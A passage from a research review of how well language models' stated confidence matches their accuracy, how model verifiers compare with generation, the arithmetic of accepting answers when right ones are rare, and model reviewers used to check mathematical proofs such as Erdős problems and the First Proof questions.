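| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every band. Its Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and always answering 10% would have scored about 0.09.

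Yet the success rate rises with the forecast, except in the last band, which contains only one conjecture. The AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 of these problems would have got four solutions by following the forecasts, compared with about two on average by choosing at random.

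High forecasts often reflected a real feature of the problem that the model could use. The model's typical mistake was to treat a plausible first step as nearly the whole proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of proving that the critical hyperbolic catenoid, a surface, has an index of four. It reduced the question to whether two explicit quantities have the right sign, but couldn't determine the signs. Its attempt at the conjecture with the 90% forecast similarly ended with inequalities it couldn't prove.

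The evidence for useful ranking is weaker than the AUROC suggests. Two of the nine solutions share one method and three share another, so the nine amount to about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They also didn't establish that the model put equal effort into every problem. If it put more effort into the ones it had rated highly, the forecasts would look better than they were.

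The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the study's design may have inflated it. The researchers asked for 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%, and the model may have raised its numbers to fill the list. Selecting problems with high forecasts also favours those whose chances the model overestimated. Nobody knows how much of the 51-point gap these two effects explain. Since the list contains no forecasts below 50%, the study can't show whether the model would recognise a hopeless problem. It also covers only one model and one branch of mathematics.

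### Tests of many models

Other studies from 2026 compare models on questions with known answers, and their results look contradictory at first.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained that 25 means a random guess.

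| Participant | Brier score | Right answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Two models had better Brier scores than the human baseline, but the lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The baseline is also just one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, and the volunteer got fewer questions right than the top models but had a lower calibration error than any model. The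 best models seem to have been about as good as this one person.

The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually assigned 25% confidence to their answers but were right far more often than that, presumably because some wrong options were easier to rule out than intended.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that they were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but getting 79% of answers right. Whether models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the difficulty of the questions. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and most were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension.

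Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and current age, estimates their age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared each stated probability with the true one from official American life tables. For estimates within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For estimates within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points between the narrowest and widest ranges, compared with 82 for the true probability.

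Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented a hard-easy effect in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This happens because confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty. Almost anyone will therefore be overconfident on a test made up of hard questions.

LifeEval also shows that calibration is separate from skill at the task. Ten of the 11 models guessed about equally well. The true probability that their guesses were right averaged between 53% and 54.5%, close to the best possible 56.8%. But their average stated confidence ranged from about 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3. The five models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Their stated confidence also followed the true probability much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94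 compared with 0.48.

### Ninety-eight per cent sure

Long reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration, though. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. The models had to find and combine several facts from different files. When the folder held only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. With irrelevant files added, its most confident answers averaged 98.4% confidence, and 81.4% of them were correct.

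Claude Fable 5 did much better. In its top confidence band, it stated 94.5% confidence with the relevant files and was right 94.8% of the time. With the irrelevant files added, it stated 93.5% confidence and was right 88.9% of the time.

The grading made the overconfidence look somewhat worse than it was. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right across all the models and both conditions. Of the wrong answers with a stated confidence, 72% were at 80 or more under the original grading, and about half still were after a provisional regrading.

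*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports the least favourable result for models. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, handwrote answers to an exam question about happiness. Six models had to match the answers to the ages and state their confidence. Lee calculated the correlation between each model's confidence and correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

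| Model | Average confidence | Right matches, no context given | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | 94% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 76% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 63% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85% | 25% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.02 |

The confidence and correlation columns cover four versions of the task that differ in the background information given. For five of the six models, confidence did not help identify right answers. Three of those five were more confident when wrong than when right.

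This result is striking, but the test was very narrow. Lee chose the texts because they go against expectation. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote the most casual one, about season tickets for ice hockey. A judge who relies on formality will be wrong about such texts, and will be more confident and more wrong the more strongly they perceive the formality. People might well make the same mistake, but Lee didn't test any. The models were tested in more than a thousand sessions, but always with the same three texts, so the results are precise for those texts and weak evidence about any others.

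A broader test of older models also found that confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, the stated confidence of 12 models averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 answered 49% of the questions correctly with a stated confidence of 82%, while GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with a stated confidence of 63%.

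### Why the results differ

Three of these studies tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it possible to follow nearly the same model from task to task:

| Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading values from charts (Sánchez) | 97.9% | 97.1% | 1 |
| Matching texts to ages, no context (Lee) | 64% | 63% | 1 |
| Combining facts from financial files (Sánchez) | 98.5% | 82.9% | 16 |
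| Settling open conjectures, Ultra version (Khaitan and colleagues) | 61.7% | 10.3% | 51 |

The model stated about 98% confidence on both the charts and the financial files, but it was right much less often on the files. Its confidence barely changed with difficulty, and it looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, the easier task, because its confidence happened to match its accuracy there. If Sánchez had published only the chart test, readers might have concluded that the model is right 98% of the time when it states 98% confidence.

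The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. Guessing someone's age from a paragraph is obviously uncertain, and the model did lower its confidence there. In the financial task, an answer assembled from several documents can look complete even if one of them was the wrong version. For the conjectures, the model gave its forecasts before doing the work, whereas in the other tasks it gave its confidence along with an answer. These forecasts depend on how much time and effort will follow, which is hard for anyone to know in advance.

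A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. In one version of Lee's task, the models divided 100% among the three possible writers instead of giving one figure for their chosen match. Lee measured the spread with entropy, which is 0 bits when one writer gets everything and 1.58 bits when all three get equal shares. DeepSeek V4 averaged 1.11 bits. Its usual confidence of about 88% in one writer, with the rest split evenly, would have given only 0.65 bits. The model therefore expressed considerably more doubt when it had to consider the alternatives, but it didn't become more accurate, and its top choice was right only 18% of the time.

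Newer models aren't always better. Lee found that, on the version without context, overconfidence fell from 60 points in OpenAI's GPT-4o to about one point in its GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text, while GPT-4o never declined. But DeepSeek V4, though much newer than GPT-4o, was just as overconfident and never declined either. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older models. None of these studies included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether the strongest current models have improved further.

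### Are people any better?

One objection is that people are overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), the Carnegie Mellon research that Bittel describes, provides the most direct comparison between people and models. Its five studies had 502, 106, 164, 110 and 110 participants, recruited online in the United States. The studies tested successive free versions of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard and Gemini, and the last two also tested Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

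In the first two studies, participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners. In one of the other three, they identified quick sketches, as in Pictionary. In another, they answered trivia about popular culture, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the last, they answered trivia about an unnamed university, which nobody could look up. In these three studies, participants also estimated their total score twice, after a practice round and at the end, without learning how they had done.

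Each cell gives the average score expected beforehand, the actual score, and the score estimated afterwards:

| | Sketches (out of 20) | Popular trivia (out of 22) | University trivia (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
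| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

People and most of the models overestimated their own performance in two of the three tasks. The exception was Sonnet, whose estimates were slightly too low in both.

Gemini's result on the sketches is the worst in the table. Gemini identified fewer than one in 20, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT also became more overconfident on the sketches, though its estimates barely changed in the two trivia tasks.

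The language models often failed to estimate their own scores more accurately after attempting a task, but some succeeded, and people did only somewhat better. Cash and colleagues measured how far each participant's estimate was from their own score. By this measure, people clearly improved on the sketches and possibly on the university trivia. They didn't improve on the popular trivia, where they lowered their average estimate to 9.7 out of 22, although guessing alone would give 11. Claude Haiku improved in both of its tasks, Claude Sonnet improved in one and got worse in the other, and ChatGPT and Gemini never improved. These results are more mixed than Bittel's account, which says that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

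In most comparisons by Cash and colleagues, the models' confidence was at least as accurate as people's. In 24 comparisons of how far estimates were from actual scores, the models did better than people in 13, worse in seven and about the same in four. In another 28 comparisons, of AUROC, they did better in ten, worse in four and about the same in 14. Both groups often did poorly. On the popular trivia, people's confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.50 when the researchers pooled everyone's answers, so it was no better than random at picking out the right ones. Claude Sonnet's AUROC was 0.65.

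The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* concludes that when people and models explicitly rate their confidence, high ratings usually go with right answers, but both give ratings that are too high.

The objection is therefore right that overconfidence doesn't set models apart from people, but this doesn't make the models' confidence figures any more reliable. Someone who acts on GPT-5.6-sol's 98% in a financial review will be wrong more often than they expect, even if a human analyst would also have been too sure.

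The data also don't show that models match people everywhere. The participants were ordinary adults who earned a cent or two per right answer, and Cash and colleagues note that it might be fairer to compare the best models with human experts. A hundred runs of one model are also less informative than a hundred people, because the model tends to give similar answers each time. Of the 2026 tests, only the one by ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the same questions to a human, and it used a single volunteer. Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians often spend years on problems with no end in sight, which suggests that experts misjudge their chances too, but the study has no forecasts from mathematicians to compare with the model's.

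## Checking an answer compared with producing one

A model's stated confidence is usually a by-product of answering, but checking a proposed answer is a separate task. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces answers to the same questions.

Directly comparing a model's accuracy at checking answers with its accuracy at producing them favours checking. If half of the proposed answers are right, a model that flips a coin will judge 50% of them correctly, but a model that guesses the final score of a basketball game will almost never be right. A model that scores 60% at checking and 50% at producing is still a poor checker, because 60% is only a fifth of the way from the 50% expected by chance to a perfect score.

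### Why checking is often easier

You can check a filled-in sudoku by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. To fill one in, you may have to try digits, run into contradictions and start again. The same is true of Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route through 50 points takes about 50 steps, but there can be around 3 × 10⁶² routes to search, and nobody knows a search method that is fast for every network.

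*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by trying candidates until one passes. The difference is how much computation the search takes. The P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid that search, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

A language model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on pairs of routes through networks, where only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. They rated each route by how much training had raised the model's probability of writing it. On new networks, the Hamiltonian cycle got the higher rating in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but the model never produced a correct cycle itself.

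A model can learn to rate answers well while almost never producing a correct one, because the rating depends on how much training changes an answer's probability. Suppose training makes a correct route 20 times as likely and leaves a wrong one unchanged. The ratings then separate the two easily, but if the model used to write the correct route once in a trillion tries, it now writes it once in 50 billion. Razin and colleagues proved that learning to check answers this way doesn't require learning to produce them.

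A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a particular model. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models solve 288 four-by-four sudokus, rate their own solutions, and keep the ones they rated highly. For Qwen2-72B, 25.8% of the kept solutions were correct, compared with 8.8% of all its solutions. Three smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing from this filtering. Those models may have seen few examples of people checking sudokus during training, though many of people checking mathematics.

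### Why checking can be hard

A proof written in prose can't be checked against a fixed list of rules, as a sudoku can. The writer leaves out steps that a reader should be able to fill in, so the checker has to decide whether each claim follows, which may be as hard as solving the original problem. Missing one error is enough to make the checker accept a false proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point and then treated them as equal everywhere. A human grader rejected the step, but another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it.

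Training may also favour producing answers over checking them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training on text directly rewards a model for writing similar text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with the writing.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that most research has found checking an answer easier than producing one, but it also cites an exception from software testing. In that experiment, models were better at writing test oracles, the parts of tests that specify a program's correct result, than at telling which oracles were correct.

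### What the experiments compared

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and questions about everyday situations. The models wrote answers, which crowd workers judged. The models and the workers also tried to pick the right answer from several options. In ten of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse at picking them, and in seven of those sets both models did. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a document when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did consistently well in both cases.

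West and colleagues hypothesized that a person who produced answers as well as a model would understand them better than the model does. They didn't claim that models score lower at checking answers than at producing them, and in their tests with images, the models scored lower at producing than at picking. The finding is therefore about how models differ from people, and it comes from models that are now several generations old.

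*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap between checking an answer and producing one. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap comes from search, as in sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and being able to write it.

To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts and tested them throughout training with questions such as "What is the cure?" and "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" Every model learned to check the facts before it could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, but in one small model it never did. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce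 the original answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

After training on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer, but when checking answers they accepted both the new and the old one as correct. The training sentences never stated that the old answer had become false.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in leading commercial models by asking about real events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so it was right 84% of the time on an even mix. That is 68% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, so the model was better at checking scores than producing them even after correcting for guessing. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' overall results.

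Song and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no gap on trivia questions. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its own answers raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues had supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues had each model check the answers it had produced. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will write "Sydney" and then accept it when checking, but it may still reject "Perth" when someone else proposes it.

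*Hard2Verify* appears to provide the strongest evidence that, in mathematics, checking an answer is easier than producing one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Pandit and colleagues kept 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps in total, and experts with access to the official solutions marked 58% of the steps correct. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

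The three models then graded their own steps. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of the model's steps that the experts marked as right (the solve rate) with the share that the model graded the same way as the experts (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

A model's verification rate can exceed its solve rate even if it misses many errors. A model that approves every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, so its two rates are equal. Its verification rate is higher if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4's summary scores across all 200 solutions imply that it accepted about 97% of the right steps and about 56% of the wrong ones. If half of the steps were right, its verification rate would be about 71%, compared with a solve rate of 50%, even though it would miss more than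 half of the errors.

Here are the main comparisons side by side:

| Study | Producing | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Writing an answer | Picking the right answer from several | Models beat people at producing but not at checking |
| Davidson and colleagues | Recalling a fact | Judging a fact that someone proposes | Checking is better until the model knows the fact well |
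| Song and colleagues, trivia | Recalling a fact | Filtering the model's own answers | Almost no gain from checking |
| Song and colleagues, sudoku | Solving a puzzle | Filtering the model's own solutions | Only the largest models gain |
| Pandit and colleagues | Writing correct proof steps | Grading the model's own steps | Checking is better on most problems |

These results are consistent because a model can be better at checking answers than at producing them and still be worse at checking them than a person is.

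A model can also close the gap by getting better at producing answers, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean poor checking. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, accuracy on school mathematics rose and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models learn from one another's answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test, and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

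### What changes a verifier's error rates

A single accuracy figure does not show separately how often a verifier accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for 15 models, each of which checked answers from all 15. They used 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and defined a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly.

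Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier questions, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong ones. Many verifiers solved the question themselves and compared results, so on hard questions they sometimes rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. In one set of hard questions, 39.1% of rejections of right answers involved this kind of mistake.

The strength of the model that wrote an answer affected verification mainly when the answer was wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong.

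Models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, but the size of the improvement depended on how hard the questions were. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the model's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics questions, it levelled off at around 65%.

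A fairly weak model can benefit a lot from a good verifier. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B, but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. The smaller model made more errors, but GPT-4o caught more of them.

Most of these verifiers were small open models, and GPT-4o was the only commercial one, so the exact rates are out of date. The writer's strength may matter more now, because today's models write much better solutions. Pandit and colleagues also found that errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their three writers, were the easiest to catch.

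Their results for 29 verifiers show how checking fails on difficult proofs. GPT-5's accuracy averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps, while GPT-4.1's averaged 56%. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the incorrect ones. The weaker verifiers generally approved nearly everything. Longer reasoning helped, unlike with basketball scores. On a 0 to 100 scale that penalises one-sided verdicts, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high. This makes sense, since a model can work out whether a proof step follows but not a basketball score it never learned.

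### When right answers are rare

Even a fairly good verifier can accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose a share *p* of the answers is right, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the right ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 answers:

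| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, wrong answers are so common that 20% of them is far more than 90% of the right ones. The middle row is realistic for research mathematics, since the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested settled about 10% of its conjectures. The share may well be lower on older and more famous problems, such as those Paul Erdős left behind.

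A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the factor is 4.5. If 10% of the answers are right, acceptance raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

Rejecting more wrong answers therefore helps much more than accepting more right ones. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 33% of the answers it accepts are then right. Accepting every right answer would raise that share only to 36%. To reach 90% while still accepting 90% of right answers, the verifier could accept only about 1.1% of wrong ones. If only 1% of answers were right, that limit would fall to about 0.1%.

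### Sampling until one answer passes

A tempting solution is to have the model keep trying until the verifier accepts something. But this doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Each try has a chance pt of giving an accepted right answer and a chance (1 − p)f of giving an accepted wrong one. A rejected answer only leads to another try with the same chances. Write s for the total chance of acceptance, pt + (1 − p)f. The chance that the first accepted answer is right is

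pt + (1 − s)pt + (1 − s)²pt + … = pt/s,

which is the same share as before.

More tries do make it more likely that the verifier will accept something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N tries is (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). For the same verifier, with 10% of answers right:

| Tries | Chance that at least one answer is right | Chance of submitting a right answer |
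|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 50 | 99% | 33% |

After 50 tries, the model has almost certainly written a right answer, but the system submits a wrong one two times out of three.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of programming tasks as the verifier, and much more thorough tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let those models match it.

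Iyengar's results seem to point the other way because the two studies calculate different shares. Iyengar calculates the share of wrong programs that the ordinary tests accepted, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. If GPT-4o gets 90% of programs right, Vicuna-7B gets 10% right, and every right program passes, then about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are right, compared with about 88% of Vicuna-7B's.

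When tasks differ in difficulty, extra tries can even make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same verifier as before. After one try, 41% of the tasks have an accepted right answer, 11% have an accepted wrong answer, and the rest have no accepted answer. With unlimited tries, every task gets an accepted answer, but only 51% of those answers are right. The extra tries add 10 percentage points of right answers and 38 of wrong ones, because most of the tasks without an accepted answer after the first try are hard.

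Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They gave one point for each correct program accepted and subtracted points for each wrong one accepted. When the penalty was four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty was large enough, it was best not to try at all.

Asking several models to judge an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight language models that judged answers to 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such verdicts accepted 96% and 53%, so it was hardly better. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting raised the share of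 questions with a right final answer by up to 4.8 percentage points.

The limit also depends on the verifier giving a plain yes or no. If it scores each answer instead, the system can submit the highest-scoring one, which may be more reliable than the average accepted answer. In Iyengar's comparison, this raised success on the mathematics problems from about 81% to between 86% and 93%, but did worse than a single judge on the science questions. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as when a proof assistant checks a correctly stated theorem, every accepted answer is right, however rare right answers are.

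### Telling weak checking from rare right answers

A model that is good at checking can still accept mostly wrong answers if few of the answers it checks are right. A better measure of its checking is t/f, the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, because this ratio doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right.

GPT-4.1 was weak at checking competition proofs. Its approval multiplied the odds that a step was right by only about 1.14, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 53%. Giving it better proofs to check would not make its approval informative. Qwen2.5-72B was similarly weak when it checked Qwen3-32B. It accepted 83% of the wrong answers, so its approval could multiply the odds by 1.2 at most. When it checked Llama-3.1-8B, the limit was about 3.1, so a verifier's performance depends partly on which model's answers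 it checks.

When GPT 5.4 checked old basketball scores, its approval multiplied the odds that a score was right by almost seven. Its checking would look weak only if right answers were rare. For example, if people proposed scores more or less at random and only 1% were right, about 94% of the scores it accepted would be wrong.

On hard problems, both explanations can apply at once. Right answers are rarer there, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers also accept a smaller share of them. Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting t and f individually, as Zhou and colleagues did.

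Comparing models with people requires the same two rates for people. *Hard2Verify* doesn't provide them, because its human experts set the answer key and so weren't scored against it. If only one submission in a hundred were correct, a human referee who accepted 90% of correct proofs and 20% of faulty ones would also approve more faulty proofs than correct ones.

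## Checking research results: model reviewers, human referees and proof assistants

A language model can write candidate proofs far faster than mathematicians can read them, so a research team needs a way to decide which proofs experts should check. In December 2025, Google DeepMind used another language model for this.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in which Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, attempted all 700 problems that the site then listed as open.

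Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. A built-in verifier, also a language model, looks for errors, and the agent revises the proof. The verifier let 212 responses through, and mathematicians then graded them. Twelve had no clear grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. The grades of the other 200 were:

| Grade | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
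| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of these 200 responses were wrong, although the verifier had accepted all of them. We can't tell from this how good the verifier was, because nobody graded the responses it rejected, and when correct answers are rare, most of the answers that even a fairly good verifier accepts will be wrong. The verifier also saved a lot of work, because the team couldn't have graded all 700 responses and instead had about 16 to read for each useful one.

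The 50 responses in the middle row are valid proofs, but of problems Erdős didn't intend. Sometimes the problem statement, either on the website or in Erdős's own version, left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. "Convolution", for instance, can mean more than one way of combining two sequences.

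The experts spent the most time checking whether an answer fitted the intended question and whether somebody had already published it. Of the 13 useful responses, five identified a published solution and three rediscovered one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of these problems, apparently without its authors noticing. The remaining five seemed new, down from nine before the experts searched further. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

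### Ten unpublished lemmas

A problem is a poor test of whether a model can find a solution if that solution may already be published. On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians therefore released ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept their answers encrypted for eight days. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each answer is a proof of roughly five pages or less. Experts have to grade the attempts, because a question can have correct proofs that an answer key doesn't include.

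The organisers first tried the questions on public models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, and two were correct.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at first gave six of the proofs a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at at least five, because the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. Staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

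Nobody intervened while Aletheia worked on the problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent and sent every answer to a separate model reviewer, which could approve it, repair it or throw it out. The reviewer threw out one answer to problem 3. Both versions ended up with answers to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Experts then graded the answers:

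| Problem | Version A: reviewer | Version A: experts | Version B: reviewer | Version B: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Repaired | Correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Repaired | Critically flawed | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

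The reviewer approved ten of these twelve answers as they stood, and the experts agreed on eight of them. It repaired the other two, but one was still badly flawed. Nine of the twelve were right, a far higher share than on the Erdős problems, though the questions were different and Google had improved the agent in between. If only the better answer to each problem is counted, Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, with one of the six disputed.

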